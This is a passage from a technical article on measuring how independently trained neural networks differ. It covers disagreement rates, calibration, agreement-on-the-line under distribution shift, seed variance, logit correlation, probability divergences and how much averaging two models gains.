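Jiang and colleagues checked the condition with ensembles of 100 networks and found the shares close to calibrated. They also proved that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed the class-aggregated calibration error, which is the sum of the differences between each share and the actual frequency, weighted by how often that share occurs. For the CIFAR-10 networks in the table, this bound was 0.098 when runs differed in initial weights, against an actual gap of 0.030, and 0.044 when they differed in both weights and data, against a gap of 0.012. The bound is loose, but it was smaller where the gap was smaller. On CIFAR-100, with different initial weights, it was 0.38 for a gap of 0.087.

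The proof also doesn't explain why independently trained networks should be calibrated as a group. It concerns averages over many runs, while in practice one pair is often enough to estimate the test error. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to how little the disagreement rate varies from pair to pair (its standard deviation was about two percentage points in the CIFAR-10 experiments). They observed this low variation but could only partly explain it.

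Kirsch and Gal (2022) raise a more basic objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. The theorem guarantees that disagreement estimates the error only if the shares are calibrated on the data at hand. Checking this requires labels, and anyone with labels can compute the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged this circularity in the final version of their paper. One could instead assume that calibration carries over from labeled data to new data. Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, which they evaluated on its test set and on CINIC-10, a set with the same classes that adds shrunken ImageNet pictures. As they included more of the images on which the networks disagreed, calibration got worse on both test sets, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Calibration is thus least reliable on uncertain images, where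 an estimate would be most useful.

However, the gap between error and disagreement stayed almost flat in Kirsch and Gal's experiment while the calibration errors grew. This is possible because E − D is a sum in which positive and negative terms can cancel, whereas the calibration error adds up absolute differences. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the regularity is real but that the calibration measures do not explain it. The evidence seems to better support a milder reading, in which calibration explains why the two rates are tied together but the bound is too crude to predict how closely.

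The theorem is simpler when written in terms of probabilities. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate a predictor would have if its own probabilities were correct. This doesn't require two training runs. If a single network's softmax probabilities are calibrated, two answers drawn at random from them will differ as often as a single draw is wrong.

### New kinds of images

Nakkiran and Bansal limited their claim to test data from the same source as the training data, and reported that the match between disagreement and error weakens on other data. Such a change of source, called distribution shift, is also when people most need to estimate error without labels.

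Jiang and colleagues compared disagreement with error on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They took ResNet-50 networks already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on one style, and tested them on the others. Networks trained on cartoons had an error rate of 25.6% on art and a disagreement rate of 25.3%. Networks trained on photographs had an error rate of 67.2% on cartoons but disagreed on only 21.0%, because they mostly made the same mistakes. Judged by disagreement alone, the photograph-trained networks would have looked like the better ones.

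A later approach does not require disagreement to equal error. Across many networks, accuracy on shifted data is often a linear function of accuracy on the original data. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter describe the same linear trend for the agreement between pairs of networks, and Moniri (2023), in *Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, notes that the two lines closely match. This pattern, called agreement-on-the-line, makes it possible to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted data without labels for that data. Suppose that pairs which agree on 90% of the original test images agree on 70% of the new ones, and that pairs which agree on 95% agree on 80%. The line through these points has a slope of 2, so a network with 92% accuracy on the original images should have about 74% on the new ones.

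This version can cope with networks that are wrong together more often than they disagree, as long as the relation between old and new data is the same for agreement as for accuracy. We can't check this using the unlabeled images. Baek and colleagues proved guarantees for linear classifiers on data in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution, a setting very different from a deep network classifying cartoons. Another label-free method, from work by Garg and colleagues that Kirsch and Gal cite, sets a confidence threshold on labeled data and counts how many new examples fall below it. It gave better estimates than plain disagreement, but it also got worse as the shift grew.

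### Sixty thousand runs

If a group of runs is calibrated, we can predict how often the runs disagree, but not whether their disagreements follow a pattern. One run might be better at recognizing cats and another at trucks, or each might get different images right by chance. Telling these cases apart takes far more than two runs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, from no training to 64 passes through the data.

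The 64-pass networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. To test whether the highest-scoring networks were actually better, Jordan split the test set into halves of 5,000 images and picked the quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on one half. On the other half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average, so their advantage did not carry over.

He then tested whether success on one image was independent of success on another. Image 776 of the test set was classified correctly by 36.2% of the runs, and image 796 by 60.7%. If these outcomes were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of runs would get both right. The observed figure was 21.83%, a statistically insignificant difference. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of images in the test set, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

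In the running pair, the two runs' errors on the same image were not independent. Jordan's result concerns a different kind of independence, between one run's errors on different images. Given how hard each image is, knowing that a run got one of them wrong gives almost no information about how it did on the rest.

If errors are independent in this sense, one can calculate how much test accuracy should vary between seeds. Let ε_i be the share of runs that err on image i. Each image is then a biased coin flip, and the variance of the accuracy on n images is:

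$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For the 64-pass networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Jordan used the small excess to estimate how much the runs differ in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, and found a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. After four passes it was 0.52 points, so undertrained networks differ in quality, and most of that difference disappears as training continues.

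With two classes, if a share q of runs choose the first class on an image, the variance of a run's error there is q(1 − q), and two runs disagree there with probability 2q(1 − q). The variance of accuracy over n test images is therefore about the disagreement rate divided by 2n. If the runs are calibrated, the error rate e can replace the disagreement rate, which gives e/(2n), the formula Jordan proves for runs with equal true accuracy. He tested it on 511 two-class tasks made by splitting the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and R² was 0.996. The accuracy of a two-class network with 10% error and 10,000 test images should vary by about 0.22 percentage points between seeds. Summers and Dinneen's ten-class ResNet-14 copies vary by about 0.2 points.

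### Coin flips on borderline images

These results suggest that a new seed does little more than draw a new answer for each image, with probabilities that the recipe and the data largely fix. A second run will almost certainly repeat an answer that nearly all runs give, so disagreement is concentrated on images where runs are split. For image 776, two runs differ 46% of the time in whether they get it right, compared with about 2% for an image that 99% of runs get right. The ResNet-56 copies of Bhojanapalli and colleagues fit this pattern, since a second copy changes wrong answers far more often than right ones.

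So the 10.7% disagreement of the running pair is weak evidence that the two networks learned different things, since their accuracy alone would have led us to expect about that much. A tiny change to one initial weight can cause about as much disagreement as a change of seed. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training and left everything else the same, and after 128 passes through the training data the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of images. Networks trained from different seeds disagreed on 5.19%.

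If one run had learned to recognize cats by their ears and another by their fur, we would expect a run that got one difficult cat right to do better on similar cats. Jordan's image pairs show almost no sign of this, but the test could miss some differences. For two images that half of the runs get right, a deviation of two percentage points from independence corresponds to a correlation of 0.08. Many weaker correlations could add up to a real difference in what the networks respond to without showing in any one pair. Networks can also use different features and still give the same answers on ordinary photographs.

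There is some evidence that runs differ in true accuracy. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy at 0.034 percentage points, about the same as on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes, it was 0.257 points, enough that a group of 50 runs would typically include two that differ by more than a point. Fine-tuning, which trains an already trained network further on a new task, can also produce runs that differ in true accuracy. For the language model BERT-large, the standard deviation of true accuracy on a paraphrase test was about 2.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the smaller BERT-base.

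## Correlation between output logits

Logit correlation compares all the scores that two networks give, including those that the disagreement rate ignores, but its value is harder to interpret.

### From two tables to one number

Summers and Dinneen flatten each network's logits for the CIFAR-10 test set into a list of 100,000 numbers, with each position holding the score for the same class and image in every list. They correlate the lists for each pair of networks and average the results. The average was between 0.871 and 0.873 whichever source of randomness they varied. Klabunde and colleagues do not list logit correlation among the functional measures in their survey, so there is less guidance on using it than on using disagreement.

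Pearson's correlation between two lists u and v, with j running over all N × C positions, is:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j (u_j-\bar u)(v_j-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (u_j-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (v_j-\bar v)^2}}$$

Spearman's correlation replaces each number with its rank in its own list and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Summers and Dinneen use Spearman's correlation and report that other coefficients lead to similar conclusions.

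Pearson's correlation stays the same if one adds a constant to every logit in a list or multiplies them all by a positive number. Spearman's stays the same under any increasing function, such as cubing every logit. Neither therefore measures differences in overall confidence. Suppose one network's logits are five times another's on every image, for example (5, 0, −5) and (1, 0, −1). Both correlations are exactly 1, so the networks rank the classes in the same order and make the same top predictions, but on this image the first network assigns its top class a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.67.

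### Offsets that leave the probabilities unchanged

Adding a constant k to all the logits of one image multiplies every term in the softmax formula by e^k, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, but the pooled correlation changes. Suppose network A gives two images the logits (2, 0) and (0, 2), and network B gives them (2, 0) and (10, 12). Both networks assign the first image probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and the second image the reverse, yet the Pearson correlation between their logits is 0.20 and the Spearman correlation is 0.45.

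Per-image offsets that two networks share can raise the correlation between their logits even when their predictions differ. If one network's logits for two images are (2, 0) and (10, 12) and another's are (0, 2) and (12, 10), the networks disagree on both images. Across all four logits, Pearson's correlation is 0.92 and Spearman's is 0.60, because both networks give the second image higher logits.

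The usual repair is to subtract each image's average logit from its logits:

$$\tilde z_c = z_c-\frac{1}{C}\sum_k z_k$$

After this centering, A and B have a correlation of 1, and B and the third network have a correlation of −1. *COSMO* (2026), a paper on combining two image classifiers, proves that only one set of logits with a mean of zero produces a given set of probabilities. Centering therefore removes exactly the part of the logits that does not affect the probabilities.

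Log-probabilities also have no arbitrary offset, so one can correlate them instead of centered logits. The result will usually differ, because an image's log-probability averaged over classes falls as the network becomes more confident. This raises the correlation between two networks that are both confident on easy images and unsure on hard ones. Subtracting each image's average log-probability removes this effect and gives exactly the centered logits, so they can be computed even when a model's provider publishes only probabilities.

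Centering does not remove differences in scale, and scale can carry useful information. *COSMO* weights each classifier by its confidence on an image. Rescaling the logits to a common range reduced the accuracy of the initial combination from 81.6% to 77.5% on one group of tasks.

Offsets probably have little effect on the running pair. The last layer computes the logit of class c as w_c · h + b_c, where h is the activity of the layer before it. The gradient of the standard loss with respect to w_c is (p_c − y_c)h, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The p_c and the y_c each sum to 1, so these gradients sum to zero across classes, and only weight decay can change the sum of the w_c. If weight decay covers the last layer, as it normally does, it should shrink that sum to less than a hundredth of its initial size over the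 roughly 49,000 training steps that Summers and Dinneen used. Every image then has nearly the same average logit across classes. Networks trained without weight decay keep the offsets from their random initial weights, so centering matters more for them.

### How much correlation the labels produce

Any two accurate networks give cat photographs a high cat score and ship photographs a high ship score, and this alone makes their logits correlate. To show how large this effect is, the table gives calculated values for a pair of hypothetical ten-class networks whose logits contain no information about the input except its correct label. Before noise, the logit of the correct class is g and the other nine are 0. Each network then adds its own independent noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to every logit.

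| Gap g | Accuracy | Disagreement rate | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 90% | 19% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4.2 | about 99% | 2% | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 10 | about 100% | about 0% | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The networks in the first row are as accurate as the pair in the running example and make independent errors, yet the Pearson correlation between their logits is 0.45. The correlation rises with accuracy, even though the networks in every row have only the labels in common.

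Spearman's correlation can be low even for networks that almost never disagree, such as those in the last row, where it is only 0.27. Nine tenths of the entries in each list belong to wrong classes, and their order is random here. Using ranks also limits how far the correct class can stand out. The running pair's Spearman correlation of 0.87 therefore means that the two ResNets also largely agree on the order of the wrong classes.

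The logits of real networks have more in common than the labels account for. Any competent classifier gives a photograph of a cat a higher score for dog than for ship, and gives a blurry photograph less extreme scores. As with disagreement, the right baseline for unrelated but competent networks is therefore closer to the observed value than the calculated baseline is, and accuracy alone is not enough to calculate it.

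Networks with more strongly correlated logits can still disagree on more predictions. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments on CIFAR-10, pairs of linear classifiers had a correlation of 0.996 and disagreed on 5.5% of images, while pairs of ResNet-18 networks had a correlation of only 0.81 and disagreed on 4.8%. One likely reason is that a network that is nearly certain of the correct class gets almost no training signal about the order of the other classes, so their order varies between runs without changing the prediction. The linear classifiers presumably often give their top classes nearly equal scores, so even tiny differences between runs can change the prediction.

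### The part that all runs share

One can make the meaning of 0.87 more precise by splitting each logit in two. Let μ(x, c) be the average logit for image x and class c over a very large number of runs of the same recipe. The logit from run r is then:

$$z_r(x,c)=\mu(x,c)+\delta_r(x,c)$$

The common part μ is the same for every run, and the run-specific part δ is whatever one run adds to it. The run-specific parts average zero by definition, and those of two independent runs are uncorrelated on average. If the run-specific parts have similar variances, the expected Pearson correlation between two runs is:

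$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)+\operatorname{Var}(\delta)}$$

A correlation of 0.87 means that about 87% of the variance in a network's logits comes from the common part and 13% from the run-specific part. The standard deviation of the run-specific part is therefore about √(0.13/0.87) = 0.39 times that of the common part. These figures are approximate for the running pair because Summers and Dinneen compute the correlation from ranks.

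Averaging the logits of n runs leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the run-specific part by n. Two such averages should therefore have a correlation of ρ/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), where ρ is the correlation between two single runs. Summers and Dinneen measured this correlation for averages of up to 20 runs, and the formula predicts their results to within about 0.002 from ρ alone.

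| Runs in each average | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured correlation | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.951 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| Predicted correlation | – | 0.931 | 0.953 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.993 |

This close match does not show that the run-specific part is noise, because the formula follows from the definition of μ. It would hold just as well if different runs had learned different features, in which case μ would be an average that no single network computes. The common part can also be wrong. If all runs misclassify the same dog as a cat, that mistake is part of μ.

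### Correlating what is left

The common part dominates the logits, so it is more informative to subtract an estimate of it and then correlate the remainders. This residual correlation measures different things depending on which estimate is subtracted.

With labels, one can subtract each class's average logits before computing the correlation. For a photograph of a cat, one subtracts the network's average logits over all cat photographs. The correlation between the residuals then shows whether two networks deviate from their cat averages in the same way on the same photograph. It would be zero for the imaginary networks whose logits carry information only about the label. For real networks, it would still include the effects of image difficulty, such as lower logits for blurry cats.

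Without labels, one can train more runs and subtract their average. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) use the average of the other runs as a reference for what the training recipe typically produces. They trained 100 small networks to separate two CIFAR-10 classes and measured the gap between the two logits, which stays the same when a constant is added to both. Two networks with similar accuracy and similar disagreement with the average of the others had clearly different gaps, with one close to undecided on more images. Their test compares the overall distribution of gaps rather than the gap on each image, so it would miss a difference between two networks that are unsure about different images.

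Subtracting an average over runs distorts the correlation between the remainders when there are few runs. If the average includes all R runs, the expected correlation is −1/(R − 1). With two runs, for example, the remainders are exact opposites and their correlation is −1. If the average includes only the other R − 2 runs, its error appears in both remainders, and the expected correlation is +1/(R − 1), or 0.5 with three runs. Either distortion is only about 0.01 with 100 runs, and estimating each network's average from a separate group of runs avoids both.

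After the part of the logits that all runs share is subtracted, independent runs of one recipe should have a residual correlation of zero on average, but individual pairs can reveal clusters. If half of the runs had found one solution and half another, pairs within each half would have positive residual correlations and pairs across the halves negative ones. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) looks for such clusters using prediction disagreement. Its 50 transformers, trained on a problem from number theory, agree on 99.2% of test predictions on average, and every pair disagrees on between 0.5% and 1.2%. If there were clusters, some pairs would be much closer than others. The paper concludes that all 50 compute one function with small independent errors. This is reasonable for the test data, but clusters that differ only on unusual inputs would not show up there.

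### Distances between probabilities

Other measures compare probabilities instead of logits, which removes the problem of offsets. The simplest is half the sum of the absolute differences between two networks' probabilities, averaged over images. Surrogate churn is a rescaled version of this sum. Two others come from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the extra loss from using probabilities q when the true ones are p:

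$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

It has no upper limit and changes if one swaps p and q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each network with the average m of the two, which makes it symmetric and limits it to log 2, or about 0.69:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The improvement in loss from averaging two networks is also a distance between their probabilities, and KL divergence carries over directly to language models.

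The next table applies these measures to two pairs of outputs for a single image in a three-class task. In the first pair, the networks assign probabilities of (0.990, 0.009, 0.001) and (0.990, 0.001, 0.009), so they swap the probabilities of the two unlikely classes. The second pair uses the logits (1, 0, −1) and (5, 0, −5) from earlier.

| | Two unlikely classes swapped | Same order, five times the scale |
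|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation of centered logits | 0.81 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.50 | 1 |
| Half the summed difference in probability | 0.008 | 0.33 |
| Surrogate churn | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| KL divergence (first to second) | 0.018 | 1.30 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.004 | 0.12 |

The first pair differs and the second pair is identical when measured by correlation, but the second pair is much further apart by every distance between probabilities. The distances are the better guide for someone who acts on the probabilities. For example, a doctor who reviews all diagnoses below 90% certainty would treat the networks in the first pair alike and those in the second pair differently.

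Differences among unlikely classes can still matter when studying what a network has learned. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the Euclidean distance between two networks' centered logits, which is large in both examples (3.1 and 5.7). It proves that the average squared distance is at least twice the KL divergence, so a small logit distance guarantees similar probabilities. The reverse holds only if no probability falls below some minimum τ, and the guarantee weakens roughly in proportion to 1/τ. With thousands of classes, τ must be tiny, and two networks can have a very small KL divergence but very different logits. The theorems cover networks with more classes than units in the last hidden layer, which includes most language models but not the ResNets in the running pair.

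This distance keeps the differences in scale that correlation discards, so it complements a correlation of centered logits. For groups of more than two networks, Klabunde and colleagues describe a measure called prediction difference, the average distance between each network's probabilities and the group's average probabilities.

### Fifteen seeds on one pretrained model

Residual correlations are easiest to interpret when the output is a measurable quantity. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) predict the activity of 1,000 brain regions in four people who watched episodes of *Friends* and several films in a scanner. The models take the video, sound and transcript as input, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity. The outputs are not logits and do not pass through a softmax, so offsets are not an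 issue.

Ying and colleagues froze the weights of Qwen3-Omni, a large pretrained model. They trained only a small adapter, which adds a correction to some of the layers, and a final layer that turns the model's internal activity into predictions. They repeated this with 15 seeds and compared all 105 pairs of the resulting models.

The adapter's corrections to the weights were nearly orthogonal between seeds, with a cosine of 0.026. The resulting changes in the model's activations became more similar with depth, with a cosine of 0.36 after one layer and 0.86 at the layer that feeds the predictions. The changes in the predictions correlated at 0.934. This correlation measures how far the seeds agree on what the adapter adds, because it is computed after subtracting the frozen model's predictions and uses the same final layer for every seed. The adapter's contribution is about 0.42 times the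 size of the whole prediction, and Ying and colleagues calculate that the seed-specific part is only 0.104 times the size of the whole prediction.

The ResNets' 0.87 is a correlation between whole predictions, so the comparable figure here must also cover the whole prediction. A part with 0.104 times the size accounts for about 1% of the variance, so by the split above, two seeds' complete predictions should correlate at roughly 0.99. The run-specific share of the variance is about 1% here and about 13% for the ResNets, which learned everything from scratch.

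The seed-specific part correlated with the measured brain activity at −0.003, so it carries no signal about the target. Averaging over seeds can therefore only remove noise, and removing all of it would raise a score of 0.326 to only about 0.328. Ying and colleagues found that changing the seed gave almost no ensemble gain, and that ensembles whose members differed only in their seed stopped improving at about 12 members.

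Their best results came from models that differed in more than the seed. They assembled 261 models with various pretrained models, final layers and settings, and the best 15 scored 0.347 together, against 0.331 for the best kind of single model. For this comparison they used another residual correlation, in which they subtract the measured activity from each prediction and correlate the errors. If the errors have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ_e between models, the variance of the averaged error is:

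$$\sigma^2\left[\rho_e+\frac{1-\rho_e}{n}\right]$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the errors that the models share limit how much ensembling can help. Using different final layers or pretrained models lowered the error correlation substantially. Changing the seed or the training data barely affected it. When two models shared 44% of their training data instead of 99%, the error correlation changed by only 0.00006.

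A low error correlation did not guarantee a good ensemble, because the more unusual models also tended to be weaker. Across 2,000 random groups of 20 models, average error correlation alone explained 5% of the variation in ensemble score and average member quality alone explained 23%, but the two together explained 97%.

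## What averaging two models gains, and where the gain comes from

With A for accuracy and f₁ and f₂ for the outputs of the two networks, the ensemble gain that Summers and Dinneen report is

$$G=A\!\left(\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}\right)-\frac{A(f_1)+A(f_2)}{2}$$

For the running pair it is 1.8 points.

The formula compares the ensemble's accuracy with the mean accuracy of the two networks, so the gain can be positive even when the better network is more accurate than the ensemble. For example, if the networks have 92% and 88% accuracy and their ensemble has 91%, the gain is 1 point. This rarely matters for independent runs of one recipe, whose accuracies are nearly equal.

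### Probabilities, logits or votes

One can average the two networks' probabilities, or average their logits and apply softmax afterwards. Because e raised to the mean of two logits is the square root of the product of the two exponentials, averaging logits amounts to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling it to sum to 1:

$$\bar p(c)=\frac{\sqrt{p_1(c)\,p_2(c)}}{\sum_k\sqrt{p_1(k)\,p_2(k)}}$$

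Averaging probabilities and averaging logits can give different answers. Suppose one network gives cat, dog and ship the probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and the other gives them (0.01, 0.39, 0.60). Averaging the probabilities gives (0.455, 0.240, 0.305), so the answer is cat. Averaging the logits gives (0.26, 0.52, 0.22), so the answer is dog. A geometric mean is small whenever one of its two numbers is tiny, so the second network's 1% for cat pulls that class down. Heskes points out in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools* that a single member giving a class zero probability rules it out for the whole ensemble.

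With two networks and two classes, averaging probabilities and averaging logits always give the same prediction. If one network gives cat a probability of 0.8 and the other gives dog 0.7, the averaged probability is higher for cat because 0.8 is larger than 0.7. The averaged logit is also higher for cat, because the gap between a network's two logits grows with the probability of the more likely class.

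Averaging logits instead of probabilities affects confidence more than accuracy. Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues compared the two methods on three small-image datasets in *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*. For ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10, averaging logits raised the average confidence from 89.4% to 96.2%. It also raised the expected calibration error, a measure of the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, from 3.0% to 7.4%. The extra confidence helped when they averaged 100 passes, with dropout switched on, through a strongly regularized network that was underconfident. The calibration error fell from 12.0% to 5.4% while accuracy stayed at about 85.4%. They recommend averaging probabilities in safety-critical uses because averaging logits also raises confidence in wrong answers, in one setting from an average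 of 51% to 95% on noisy images.

Voting between two networks gives no expected gain over their mean accuracy if ties are broken at random. When the networks agree, the vote changes nothing, and when they disagree, it is a tie. With more networks, voting can help, but it doesn't use each network's confidence.

Summers and Dinneen say they average the networks' "predictions" but don't specify whether these are probabilities or logits. The 1.8 points would probably be similar either way, because the choice had little effect on accuracy in the experiments of Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues.

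### Averaging never changes a shared answer

Suppose both networks give their highest score to cat. Then for any other class k,

$$f_1(\text{cat})>f_1(k)\quad\text{and}\quad f_2(\text{cat})>f_2(k)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{f_1(\text{cat})+f_2(\text{cat})}{2}>\frac{f_1(k)+f_2(k)}{2}$$

The average therefore also predicts cat. The argument works for both probabilities and logits, and for a weighted average as long as no weight is negative.

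All the gain in accuracy therefore comes from inputs on which the two networks disagree, which for the running pair are 10.7% of images. Averaging doesn't change the answers on the other 89.3%, including those where both networks give the same wrong answer. If the pair resembles the ResNet-56 networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, these shared mistakes cover about 4% of images, and no weighting of the two networks can correct them.

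### Splitting the gain into its sources

On any input, both networks can be right, exactly one can be right, both can give the same wrong answer, or they can give different wrong answers. Let u be the share of inputs on which exactly one network is right, J the joint error rate, and v the share on which the networks give different wrong answers (written s in the formula for the joint error rate). Let q be how often the average is right when exactly one network is right, and r how often it is right when the networks give different wrong answers.

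| Answers of the two networks | Share of inputs | Mean accuracy of the two | Accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 − u − J | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one right | u | ½ | q |
| Both wrong, same answer | J − v | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | v | 0 | r |

Multiplying each accuracy by its share and subtracting gives the gain:

$$G=u\left(q-\tfrac12\right)+v\,r$$

The disagreement rate is u + v, so the gain depends on how often the networks disagree and how well averaging resolves those disagreements. Accuracy falls if q is below one half and the correct answers from the last row do not offset the loss.

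The value of q depends on the networks' margins. If one network answers cat and the other dog, the average scores cat above dog exactly when

$$f_1(\text{cat})-f_1(\text{dog})>f_2(\text{dog})-f_2(\text{cat})$$

So the ensemble picks the class predicted by the network with the wider margin between the two disputed classes, unless a third class scores higher than both. With two classes, q is how often the more confident network is the correct one. An ensemble of two networks gains accuracy when their confidence helps predict which of them is correct.

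### How two wrong answers can average to a right one

The average can be right when both networks are wrong, so r can be above zero. For example, if the classes are cat, dog and ship, two networks shown a photograph of a dog might give the probabilities (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.40, 0.45). The first predicts cat and the second predicts ship, but their averaged probabilities are (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), so the average predicts dog. Averaging the logits instead gives the probabilities (0.28, 0.43, 0.28), which also predicts dog.

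If the photograph shows a cat instead, the same outputs make the average worse than its members, because one network was right and the average predicts a class that neither network chose. This lowers q.

When two networks are both wrong, averaging their probabilities can give the correct answer only if both are fairly unsure. If one network gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.75 or more, the correct class has at most 0.25 and trails by at least 0.5. The other network prefers a different wrong class, so it gives the correct class less than 0.5 and cannot make up the deficit. Averaging logits has no such limit. In the earlier example, where the networks output (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.39, 0.60), averaging logits changes the predictions "cat" and "ship" to "dog".

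### The running pair

The published figures for the running pair give the disagreement rate and the gain, but neither u nor v. If v is zero, u is 10.7% and

$$q=\frac12+\frac{1.82}{10.7}\approx0.67$$

Choosing at random between the two networks' answers would get 535 of the 1,070 disputed images right, while averaging gets about 717 right. Always picking the correct network would gain 5.35 points, so averaging achieves about a third of the possible gain.

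With the estimate from the ResNet-56 networks, v is about 1.15% and u about 9.55%. If the average is never right when both networks are wrong, q rises to 0.69, and if it is right in a third of those cases, q is 0.65. In each case, the average is right about two-thirds of the time when exactly one network is right.

### Squared error

Accuracy is a hard quantity to analyze, because a tiny change in the scores can turn a right answer into a wrong one. For some losses, the gain from averaging has an exact and much simpler form. The oldest result concerns networks that predict a number and have their squared error as the loss. Here, and for all losses below, the gain is the mean loss of the members minus the loss of the average, so that a positive gain is an improvement. For two predictions f₁ and f₂ and a true value y:

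$$\frac{(f_1-y)^2+(f_2-y)^2}{2}-\left(\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}-y\right)^2=\frac{(f_1-f_2)^2}{4}$$

The gain in squared error from averaging two predictions doesn't depend on the true value. If the predictions are 8 and 14 and the truth is 10, the squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. The average prediction, 11, has a squared error of 1, so the gain is 9. If the truth is 20, the mean squared error is 90 and the average prediction's is 81, so the gain is again 9. In both cases, the gain is a quarter of the squared difference between the predictions, 6²/4.

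Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved this for any number of networks and any positive weights that sum to one. The ensemble's squared error is the weighted average of the members' squared errors minus the weighted variance of the members' predictions around the ensemble's prediction. They call this variance the ambiguity, which differs from the ambiguity of a group of classifiers. Estimating it requires no labels, so one can measure the gain as precisely as one likes with enough unlabeled data.

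The ensemble's error cannot be negative, so the members' average error on an input is at least as large as the ambiguity there. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to decide which examples to label next. They trained five networks to reproduce a simple step-shaped function and repeatedly added to the training set the input with the largest ambiguity out of 800 random candidates. The ensemble's error was clearly lower than with randomly chosen examples. Small ambiguity does not imply small error, because all the members can agree on a wrong answer.

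The result applies to classifiers if their probabilities are scored by squared error (the Brier score). Averaging two networks' probabilities then improves on the mean of their Brier scores by a quarter of the squared difference between their probabilities, summed over classes.

### Log loss

Most classifiers train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If one averages logits, the label cancels again. With y as the correct class, the average's log loss is

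$$-\log\frac{\sqrt{p_1(y)\,p_2(y)}}{\sum_c\sqrt{p_1(c)\,p_2(c)}}=\frac{-\log p_1(y)-\log p_2(y)}{2}+\log\sum_c\sqrt{p_1(c)\,p_2(c)}$$

The fraction on the right is the mean loss of the two networks, so the gain is

$$G_{\log}=-\log\sum_c\sqrt{p_1(c)\,p_2(c)}$$

The sum is 1 if the two networks give identical probabilities and smaller otherwise, so the gain is zero for identical outputs and positive for all others. Heskes derives the general version for any number of models and any weights. He also shows that when two models' outputs are close, the gain is approximately an eighth of the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For the dog photograph, the KL divergences sum to 0.66, so the approximate gain is 0.082. The exact gain is 0.084.

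Averaging the two models' probabilities gives a gain equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean of p₁(y) and p₂(y) to their geometric mean. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) shows that this gain is also never negative, but that it depends on which class is correct.

The gain in loss and the gain in accuracy can have opposite signs. The next table uses the outputs (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.40, 0.45), for which both kinds of average give dog the highest probability.

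| Correct class | Gain in accuracy | Gain in log loss, averaged probabilities | Gain in log loss, averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −0.5 | 0.144 | 0.084 |
| Dog | +1 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Ship | −0.5 | 0.144 | 0.084 |

If the photograph shows a dog, averaging the probabilities gives the right answer where both networks were wrong, but the log loss doesn't improve because both networks already gave dog a probability of 0.40. If it shows a cat, averaging improves the log loss but lowers the accuracy.

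The loss can also improve when the networks never disagree. The logits (1, 0, −1) and (5, 0, −5) differ only in confidence, so averaging the logits cannot affect accuracy, but the gain in log loss is 0.16.

### Bias, variance and diversity

Wood and colleagues place these results in a theory that covers many losses. It starts from the standard split of a model's expected loss into noise, bias and variance. The expected loss is averaged over many trainings with fresh randomness, which may come from the data or just from the seed. Noise is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because labels are partly random. Bias is the extra loss of the average prediction over those trainings. Variance is the further loss that a single training adds by deviating from the average prediction.

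For an ensemble of m models there is a fourth term:

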